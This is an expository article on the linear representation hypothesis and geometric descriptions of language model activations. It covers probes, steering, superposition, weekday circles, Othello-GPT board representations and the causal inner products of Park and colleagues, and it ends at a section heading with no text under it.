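# The linear representation hypothesis and differential-geometric descriptions of language model representations

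## Activations, directions and manifolds

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes long lists of numbers along the way, and interpretability researchers try to work out how those numbers encode what the text is about. Their most popular answer is the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), a family of claims that models encode concepts as directions in the space of these numbers, so that moving in one direction makes the text more positive in tone, for example, and moving in another makes it more French. The idea goes back to early work on word vectors, but the name caught on only recently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025.

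Since 2024, researchers have also found concepts laid out on circles, helices and other curves. Some describe these shapes using differential geometry, the mathematics of smooth curves and surfaces and of the lengths and angles on them.

### From text to activations and back

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its embedding, a vector the model learned in training. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a small model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers in each vector. That model also adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text.

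The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, each one computes something from the current vector x and adds the result back in:

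- x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)
- x ← x + feedforward(x)

The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the stream's size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It also points out that the individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Any meaning therefore has to lie in directions or shapes.

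The model turns its last activation into a prediction by taking the inner product of that activation with one learned vector per vocabulary token. These vectors form the unembedding matrix, and each inner product is a token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Suppose the text is "The day after Monday is" and the only candidates are three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Tuesday", 1 for "a" and 0 for "Wednesday". Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

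### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the model's activations encode. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, for instance whether the text is a question or is about dogs. In the simplest encoding, each feature has one direction, and the activation contains that direction in proportion to the feature's value. Ferrando and colleagues give the classic example from word vectors. The vector for "Madrid" minus the vector for "Spain" acts as a capital-of direction, and adding it to the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris".

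Some properties take more than one number to describe. A place on a map takes two, latitude and longitude, and Lee and colleagues list both among the quantities that researchers have read linearly from Llama 2. The natural way to represent such a property is with a subspace, which is the set of all sums of multiples of a few chosen directions. Two directions span a plane through the origin.

To find a direction, researchers usually train a probe, a simple function that predicts a feature from an activation. A linear probe takes the inner product of the activation with a learned vector and sometimes adds a constant. To build one for sentiment, you collect activations from cheerful and gloomy sentences, fit the vector that best separates them, and test it on sentences you held back. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flag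 requests for help with cyberattacks, using a fraction of the compute needed to prompt a second language model. They also found that probes fitted to short prompts did badly on long ones, so a direction that works on one kind of text may not work on another.

The vector that encodes a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. Garg and colleagues call the first a representation vector and the second a probe vector. In a toy model with two-number activations, suppose "about cats" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with 2 units of cat and 3 units of happy then has the activation (5, 3). The dot product of this activation with cat's representation vector is 5, which overstates the amount of cat because the happy vector also adds to the first coordinate. The dot product with the probe vector (1, −1) is 2, the correct amount.

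A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, which means changing an activation in the middle of a run and observing the output. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging its activations and subtracting the average over all the emotions. Then they asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices,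 but it leaves open whether each emotion is represented only along that one line, since steering along a line can also work when the representation has a more complicated shape.

A space of 768 dimensions holds only 768 directions at exact right angles, and a model almost certainly needs more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero most of the time, the network stored extra features in directions that were no longer at right angles, which caused some interference. Superposition is this storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are nearly orthogonal when the space is large. It is useful because many features are rarely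 active together. Few texts are about both dogs and tax law, for example, so those two features seldom interfere with each other. Garg and colleagues proved that if only a few features are active at a time, the number that a model can store and read linearly may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network used to separate those features. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its first half multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives a strength for every dictionary vector. Its second half multiplies each vector by its strength and adds the results. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. The best-known example is a vector in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. When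 researchers increased its strength, the model produced text about the bridge. Such dictionaries are far from complete. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah noted that a dictionary with 13 million features had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, although Claude could answer questions about individual street intersections. He guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

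### Seven weekdays on a circle

Directions suit properties that come in amounts, but weekdays repeat in a cycle. In an idealised example, a model places the seven days in order at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, in a plane inside its activation space, starting with Monday at (1, 0). *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported rough versions of this arrangement in real models.

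Linear algebra is still useful here, because the plane is an ordinary two-dimensional subspace and two linear probes recover both coordinates of any day. One direction is not enough to recover both. Along Monday's direction, for example, Monday has the value 1, but Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62.

The circle is an example of a manifold, a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional set that looks flat from close up. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is one because the angle is enough, even though the plane has two dimensions and the activation may have thousands. The tangent direction at a point is the direction of the curve there, and at Monday it is (0, 1). A step of 0.1 in that direction ends only 0.005 off the circle. A step of 0.90, as long as the arc from Monday to Tuesday, ends 0.39 away from Tuesday. A straight line therefore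 approximates the circle well only over short distances.

The same thing shows up in the distances between days. The chord between two days is the straight line through the plane, and the arc is the path along the circle.

| Days apart | Chord | Arc | Chord's midpoint to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 0.22 |

The choice between the chord and the arc hardly matters for neighbouring days, but it matters a good deal for Monday and Thursday. The midpoint of their chord is 0.22 from the centre of the unit circle and 0.81 from the nearest weekdays, Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers call such a point off-manifold, meaning that it lies away from the region where the model's natural activations are. Given this point, the model might output a mixture of all seven days, "Tuesday" or nonsense, and only an experiment can show which,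 because the geometry alone isn't enough to predict the output.

The distance between two activations depends on the metric and on which paths are allowed. A Riemannian metric gives an inner product at each point. This determines the length of each tiny step, and adding up the steps gives the length of a path. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given metric. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, and lengths are measured in the ordinary way. If paths may cross the plane, the geodesic from Monday to Thursday is the chord. If they must stay on the circle, it is the arc through Tuesday and Wednesday, while the geodesic from Monday to Friday runs backwards through the weekend. Ordinary length is only one choice of metric. Another is a pullback metric, which measures a small change in an activation by its effect in another space. If that space is the model's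 output probabilities, the usual metric there is the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how easily two nearby distributions can be told apart.

Many curves can pass through the seven points that represent the days of the week. Claiming that the model represents the days on a circle implies that the points between them also have meaning. Olah suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour a continuous feature over seven separate ones.

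### Two meanings of "curved"

The weekday circle lies in a flat plane and has extrinsic curvature, which means that it bends within the space around it. It has no intrinsic curvature, which is curvature that can be detected by measurements made within the manifold. If the circle is cut at one point, it can be straightened into a segment 6.28 long without changing any length along it. Helices and all other curves also lack intrinsic curvature.

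A manifold needs at least two dimensions to have intrinsic curvature, but some two-dimensional surfaces have none. A cylinder, for example, is intrinsically flat because a sheet of paper can be rolled into one without stretching. A sphere is intrinsically curved. A path from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back up to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles, which no triangle on flat paper can have. This curvature is also why every flat map of the Earth distorts distances somewhere.

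Adding features that lie on circles can produce an intrinsically flat surface. Suppose a model stores weekdays on a circle in one plane and months on a circle in a second plane at right angles to the first, and adds the two vectors. The possible sums form a closed surface like the skin of a doughnut. This surface is intrinsically flat because small steps in weekday and month combine by Pythagoras's theorem, as they do on a flat sheet of paper. Intrinsic curvature also depends on the metric, so a flat plane of activations can be intrinsically curved if steps are measured by their effect on the output.

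A researcher who calls a representation "curved" may mean that straight lines between its points leave the manifold. This is true of the weekday circle, even though two linear coordinates can describe it. The researcher may instead mean that no flat chart preserves the manifold's distances, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

Recent experiments give mixed evidence even for the milder meaning. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied numerical tasks and concluded that purely linear descriptions of concepts are often inadequate. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the language model Qwen represented numbers on a curve but compared them using a single direction. When activations lie on a curve, what do manifolds, metrics and geodesics explain or predict that directions and subspaces do not? And does the model's computation depend on the curve?

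## Stating what "linear representation" claims

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims, so whether a curved representation counts against the hypothesis depends on which claim you mean. For example, a circular representation of the seven days of the week refutes some of these claims but is consistent with others.

### From word analogies to a popular assumption

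In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and two colleagues reported that the word vectors in a neural language model roughly satisfied equations such as "king" − "queen" ≈ "man" − "woman", the same pattern as in the Madrid and Paris example. To test how general the pattern is, researchers take analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" and check whether adding and subtracting the vectors gives the right word. Even then, the answer depended on the test. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, got 75% right on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

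Psychologists used the phrase in 1976 for the idea that people place numbers along a mental line. Its current meaning spread after Elhage, Hume and colleagues described features as directions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Lee and colleagues counted 149 new papers using the phrase in 2024 and 447 in 2025. When they sorted papers by how they used it, the largest group by far took the hypothesis for granted to justify a method, such as a linear probe or an SAE. This makes precise wording important, because a result about one feature in one layer can't justify a method applied to another feature in another layer.

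### All features or some features

The 2022 formulation left open whether it covered every feature. In a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Smith thought the weak version was well supported but the strong one was speculative, because finding many features that are directions gives little evidence about the features nobody has found.

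One of Smith's arguments is that a system can know something without storing it explicitly. A chess program might move its knights correctly because many small mechanisms work together, with no vector that represents the rule. Smith took this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that not all knowledge can be explicitly represented. If a program looks up a rule, something has to apply the rule, and if that also works by looking up a rule, the chain never ends. The argument makes a convincing case that a complete list of features wouldn't explain everything a model does. It is less convincing against the strong version as stated, because a defender can reply that such knowledge isn't a feature of the activations at all. Smith has grown more confident, and later wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title.

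Counterexamples are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list several, including the circles that represent weekdays and months and a type of recurrent network that encodes a token's position in a concentric pattern. In each case the activations encode the property, but no single direction captures it. One such case refutes a claim about all features, unless the claim's defender redefines "feature" to exclude that case, which Smith described as common.

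### Three claims about "king" and "queen"

Narrowing the claim to one concept doesn't settle its meaning either. Victor Veitch recalled in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that he had wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true and soon switched to asking what it meant. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that researchers had been making about concepts such as gender:

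- **Subspace:** the differences "queen" − "king", "woman" − "man" and so on all lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the probability that the concept has a given value.
- **Intervention:** adding one vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved how these fit together at the end of a language model. Let h be the last activation and u(w) the unembedding vector of the word w. The logit of w is h·u(w), and the softmax total cancels when you compare two words:

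log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h·u("queen") − h·u("king") = h·(u("queen") − u("king"))

If the subspace version holds for the unembedding vectors, the difference in the last bracket equals αg, where g is a gender direction that all such pairs share and α is a positive number that varies by pair. The log-odds are then αh·g, so g works as a linear probe for gender. For example, if αh·g is 2, "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "king".

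Steering adds a vector s to h, which adds s·(u("queen") − u("king")) to the log-odds. If that product is 1, the odds of "queen" over "king" rise from 7.4 to about 20. But s must also leave the language unchanged, so its product with the English–French difference, u("roi") − u("king"), must be zero. The same condition applies to every other concept that can vary independently of gender. The right steering vector therefore depends on those other concepts and need not point along g in the model's ordinary coordinates. Park and colleagues showed that the two match under a suitable inner product.

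The direction g can also differ from a probe trained on ordinary text. If French texts were mostly about men, the probe might partly detect French as well as gender. Word pairs that differ only in gender don't have this problem.

These proofs apply only to the last layer, because they need the softmax to come straight after h. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network, and cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering both worked best at the 15th layer. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch. The proofs also need pairs of words that differ in one respect, which are hard to find for a concept with no clear opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definitions to concepts without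 a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

### What kind of thing a feature is

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the hypothesis as a family of claims that put features in different mathematical objects. A feature can be a displacement, meaning the constant difference v between activations with and without some property. It can be a probe, meaning a vector w whose product w·h gives the property's value. It can also be one term in a sum,

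h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each Wᵢ is a feature's vector, xᵢ is its strength and b is a constant. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis in this form, and SAEs add the assumption that most of the strengths are zero. Finally, a feature can be a whole subspace, such as the plane that contains the weekday circle.

A displacement, a probe and a term in a sum are all stored as a list with one number per dimension, so it's easy to estimate one and use it as another. Yao and colleagues describe a case of this confusion within a single study. Arditi and colleagues had computed a vector for a model's tendency to refuse requests by subtracting one average activation from another. In one experiment they added this vector to activations at its original length, and in another they removed each activation's component along it. The vector's length affects the addition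 but not the removal. Both experiments worked, but the first supports a claim about a displacement of a certain size and the second a claim about a line. Calling both "the refusal direction" hides this difference. These objects also respond differently to a change of coordinates, which matters when measuring angles between them.

### Features that add and scale

None of this says that a linear feature must have only one dimension, although the 2022 definition suggested as much. Chris Olah, one of its authors, went back to it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and concluded that it had run together two claims. One was that features are one-dimensional. The other was that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he broke down into two properties:

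- **Composition as addition:** when two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction.

Olah considered the second claim much deeper. He wrote that most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but that researchers have to rethink even basic things, such as how to interpret a network's weights, if features don't add and scale.

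The weekday circle can pass this test. Suppose a clear reference to Tuesday puts the activation at Tuesday's point on a circle of radius 1. A reference half as strong should then lie at the same angle and at radius 0.5. The points for all strengths fill a disc, where the angle represents the day and the radius represents the strength of the reference. This could be tested at the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, which is off the manifold and lies near the centre, at the angle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If Olah's definition holds for the whole disc, that point should act like a faint mixture of Tuesday and Wednesday. Nonsense output from the model would be evidence that the definition doesn't hold for the whole disc.

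The definition is more permissive about dimension than the 2022 wording, but it still restricts the geometry. Every point on the curve lies on a ray from the centre, and the meaning must stay the same along each ray. Olah allowed for a constant offset that moves the centre away from zero. The definition rules out a concentric code, in which the same direction means different things at different distances. Existing evidence from probes and steering remains relevant, because each ray is a direction with a fixed meaning even when it belongs to a larger feature. Olah presented the definition as provisional. He considered also requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but he wasn't confident about how to state this condition or whether it belonged in the definition.

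### Fixing the model, layer, feature and data

The weak version, that some features are directions, has the opposite problem to the strong one. One good example proves it, and no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always say that the feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues argue that this makes the weak version useless as a scientific hypothesis, even though most papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis mean something like it.

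Support for the weak version in one case also doesn't carry over to others. One study of "gender" may test whether "king" turns into "queen", while another tests whether a sentence about a nurse leads the model to assume a woman. Models also change, so a result about one may not hold for its successor. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while evidence accumulates.

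They propose replacing the general hypothesis with many small ones. For each, you fix a model M, a location l such as a layer, and a distribution D of inputs. You specify the feature by a function y(x) that gives the correct label for each input x, together with a loss ℓ that scores errors and a tolerance ε. Here h(x) denotes the activation of M at l. This setup allows two separate claims.

**Formation.** The model represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

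E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

Here E means the average. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the left side is the probe's error rate, and ε = 0.05 requires 95% accuracy.

**Use.** The model uses that representation if a stated intervention I has the right effect. In symbols, the replacement

h(x) → I(h(x))

has to change the output of M in the way that a change in the feature should. Ordinary steering is the case I(h) = h + cs, where s is a steering vector and c sets its strength.

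A probe can establish formation but not use.

The formation claim also depends heavily on the labels. The ideal weekday circle passes if the labels are the names of the days, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the rest. It fails if the labels are the numbers 0 to 6. Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale, so the best linear fit gives Monday a 2 and Sunday a 4 instead of 0 and 6. "The model represents weekdays linearly" is therefore true or false of the same seven points depending on what the probe is asked to predict. Passing the formation test also doesn't show that one direction is enough, because W is a matrix and a feature may have several coordinates.

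### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case where the choice of labels changes whether a representation appears linear comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games. The model saw only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, but learned to choose a legal next move 99.99% of the time. Memorising games can't account for this. When the researchers excluded one opening move from training, which removed a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

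They then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same model with different labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

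| Method | Accuracy at the first point probed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest colour | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained network reached only 37%, so the high accuracies come from something the model learned. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost the same accuracies for the new labels, from 90.8% to 99.5%, and found that the linear probe worked even on a single-layer model.

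The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then the product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Plotted as the corners of a square, the four combinations put black at two opposite corners and white at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe therefore can't separate black discs from white ones even if the activation contains both numbers, while a nonlinear probe can learn to multiply them. The linear probe still does better than chance, presumably because the empty squares are the same under both sets of labels. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the task better, since the model has to predict moves for both sides.

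With ε = 0.05, the formation claim for black and white is false at every layer of this model. The claim for mine and yours is true from the third of the eight points that Nanda and colleagues probed onward. The results are compatible because they concern different features.

To test whether the model uses the linear representation, Nanda and colleagues added a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the residual stream at each layer to change one square in the model's representation of the board. They then compared the model's moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 0.10 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, when a disc was flipped, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The more complicated method of Li and colleagues, which repeatedly adjusts the activation until a nonlinear probe reports the new board, left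 0.12. This is strong evidence that the model uses the linear representation.

The board representation may not be the only thing the model acts on. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Steering still worked there, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without it, so Nanda and colleagues guessed that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves. Testing a use claim on whole games could therefore miss a difference between openings and endings, which is a practical reason to state D.

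Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how researchers label the quantity it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. You could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and the second label is quite natural because Newton's law uses the square. If researchers may pick whichever label makes the probe work, the formation claim becomes as hard to refute as the weak hypothesis. They can guard against this by stating the label in advance and reporting the labels that failed. Evidence about use also helps, because it shows whether the rest of the model treats the quantity as the label suggests.

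The table sets out the versions and the evidence that would count against each.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every feature is one direction | One feature that the model uses and that no single direction captures |
| Weak | Some features are directions | Nothing, since one example proves it |
| Subspace, or displacement | Changing a concept always moves the vector along the same line | Pairs whose differences point in clearly different directions |
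| Measurement, or probe | A linear function reads the concept | Linear probes that fail on new examples |
| Intervention | Adding one vector changes only the target concept | No change in the target, or changes in other concepts |
| Sparse sum | An activation is a sum of a few feature vectors | Activations that no short sum from a fixed dictionary can match |
| Multi-dimensional subspace | A feature lies within a few stated dimensions | The feature is still readable after someone removes those dimensions |
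| Olah's definition | Features add and scale, whatever their dimension | Two meanings on one ray, or features whose vectors don't add |
| Formation, for a given M, l, D and feature | Some linear probe has an average loss of at most ε | The best linear probe has a loss above ε |
| Use, for the same setting and a stated intervention | Changing the representation changes the output to match | The output doesn't change as predicted |

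## Choosing an inner product

To compare two concept directions, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. This calculation needs an inner product, and the usual choice is the Euclidean one, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. But a space has many inner products. Each has the form

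⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb

where M is a symmetric matrix that makes ⟨a, a⟩ positive for every nonzero vector a. The Euclidean inner product is the case where M is the identity matrix. The length of a is √⟨a, a⟩, the cosine is ⟨a, b⟩ divided by the two lengths, and the projection of a onto b is b multiplied by ⟨a, b⟩/⟨b, b⟩. All of these depend on M, and so does the claim that two directions are orthogonal.

Training doesn't determine which M to use. If you multiply every unembedding vector u by an invertible matrix A and every last activation h by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse transpose of A, each logit h·u stays the same because the two matrices cancel. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it has the same value for all these versions of the model. The Euclidean angles between the vectors, however, can differ between versions.

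### Probes and steering vectors change differently

Suppose a model represents "about cats" with the vector (1, 0) and "happy" with the orthogonal vector (0, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) sends (x, y) to (x + y, y), so it turns these vectors into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.71. No information is lost, because the matrix is invertible.

The new vectors are those of the earlier toy model, in which the example text had the activation (5, 3) and the probe (1, −1) correctly measured 2 units of cat. In the original coordinates, the same text is at (2, 3), and the probe (1, 0) measures 2. The inverse transpose of the map has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and multiplying the original probe by it gives the new probe.

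The steering vector for cat also started at (1, 0). It is a displacement, so it transforms by the map itself, which leaves it at (1, 0). The cosine between the probe and the steering vector is now 0.71. They are different kinds of object and looked identical only because of the original coordinates.

Yao and colleagues proved that, in a space of at least two dimensions, no rule for converting probes into nonzero steering vectors holds under every invertible change of coordinates. In the plane, for example, the probe (1, 0) reads the first coordinate, so it stays the same if you stretch the second coordinate or add a multiple of the first coordinate to the second. The matching steering vector would have to stay the same too. But stretching changes any vector with a nonzero second coordinate, and the addition changes any vector with a nonzero first coordinate, so only the zero vector stays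 the same under both.

An inner product gives a rule for converting between probes and vectors in activation space, which is to multiply by its matrix M or by the inverse of M. Researchers who add a probe's weights to an activation, or compute the cosine between a probe and a steering vector, have therefore chosen an inner product, even if they don't say so.

### Making independent concepts orthogonal

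Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product based on the meanings of words. They started from word pairs such as "king" and "queen", which they call counterfactual pairs and which give the gender direction g. Pairs such as "king" and "roi" give an English–French direction f. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Gender and English–French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't switch from English to both languages at once.

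A causal inner product makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, so gᵀMf = 0 for the gender probe g and the language probe f. A steering vector s for gender must satisfy s·g > 0 and, to leave the language unchanged, s·f = 0. The vector Mg meets both conditions, so M converts the gender probe into a steering vector for gender. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space together with gender, Mg is the only direction that satisfies s·g > 0 and leaves all the other concepts unchanged.

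Finding M from concepts alone would take a vast number of them, since Llama 2's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Park and colleagues instead assumed that when s and t are the steering vectors of two separable concepts, s·u and t·u are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. They reasoned that if you pick a word at random from the model's vocabulary and learn that it is French, you learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption might fail for words drawn from ordinary text.

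Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Let the columns of a matrix G be the directions of as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, scaled to have length 1 under M. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. The columns are orthogonal and have length 1, so GᵀMG = I, and therefore MG = G⁻ᵀ.
2. The steering vectors are the columns of MG. They are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so (MG)ᵀΣ(MG) is a diagonal matrix, which we can call D⁻¹.
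3. Substituting G⁻ᵀ for MG gives Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, and inverting this gives GᵀΣ⁻¹G = D.

Since D is diagonal, the concept directions are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹. Park and colleagues set D to the identity, which gives

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

They had no principle for choosing D. A different D would keep these concept directions orthogonal but change their relative lengths, and therefore the angles between other vectors.

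The formula amounts to whitening, a standard operation that rescales a cloud of points until it has the same spread in every direction. The formula also solves the problem in the cat example. If the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors was originally the identity, the change of coordinates turns it into the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying this inverse by the probe (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the correct steering vector. The estimate changes along with the coordinates, so every equivalent version of the model gives the same cosines.

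For activations, the same choice gives a steering vector s the squared length sᵀΣs, which is the variance across the vocabulary of the changes s makes to the logits. Weighting the words by their current probabilities would make the inner product vary from one activation to another, as a Riemannian metric does.

### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 27 concepts. The concepts included verb forms ("accept" and "accepts"), plurals, capital letters, countries and their capitals, gender, common and rare synonyms, and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. The researchers used only words that were single tokens, which excluded "princess", for example.

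For each word pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs for that concept and projected the pair's own difference onto that average. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences lined up with the average much better than those of random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". This is perhaps unsurprising, since an object has many parts that could be paired with it.

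Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product, but related concepts, such as the verb forms, were not. The Euclidean inner product also worked fairly well in Llama 2, although the rare-synonym direction overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the Euclidean inner product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still worked. Park and colleagues suggested that initialisation or a side effect of training may have spread Llama 2's unembedding vectors almost evenly.

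Park and colleagues also used Σ⁻¹g to steer the model. Given "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector changed this to "Queen", and adding larger multiples changed it to "queen". Across a set of such prompts, steering raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" about the same. This is good evidence that the method finds usable steering vectors, at least in the last layer. They leave open whether the same inner product suits earlier layers.

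### Categories as polytopes

For concepts without counterfactual pairs, such as "is an animal", Park and colleagues (2025) instead required that steering towards "animal" raise the probability of animal words without changing their probabilities relative to one another. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. If "cat" had a larger dot product than "dog", steering towards "animal" would also make "cat" more probable relative to "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero with the animal vector.

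The shared value gives the animal vector a definite length as well as a direction, so adding and subtracting such vectors makes sense. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is then represented by a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each value. Three values give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron.

Hierarchical relations between concepts become orthogonality relations between vectors. Steering towards "animal" shouldn't favour mammals over birds, so the animal vector must be orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It is also orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. For example, suppose animal is (2, 0, 0), mammal is (2, 1, 0) and bird is (2, 0, 1). Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.8 because they share the animal component. Park and colleagues note that this similarity could make it hard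 for an SAE to separate "mammal" from "bird", and that a dictionary with separate entries for "animal" and for the difference between "mammal" and "animal" might work better.

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scaled the projections so that a member should score 1 and any other word 0. Held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. In a steering test, moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptiles over mammals changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so many individual word pairs did shift. Llama 3 gave similar results for the noun categories.

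The right angles appeared under the causal inner product but not under the Euclidean one. Other researchers have connected hierarchies with hyperbolic space, a curved space with enough room for the branches of a tree. Park and colleagues found no such connection in these models, and their account needs only a flat space and one fixed inner product.

### Would random vectors pass the same tests?

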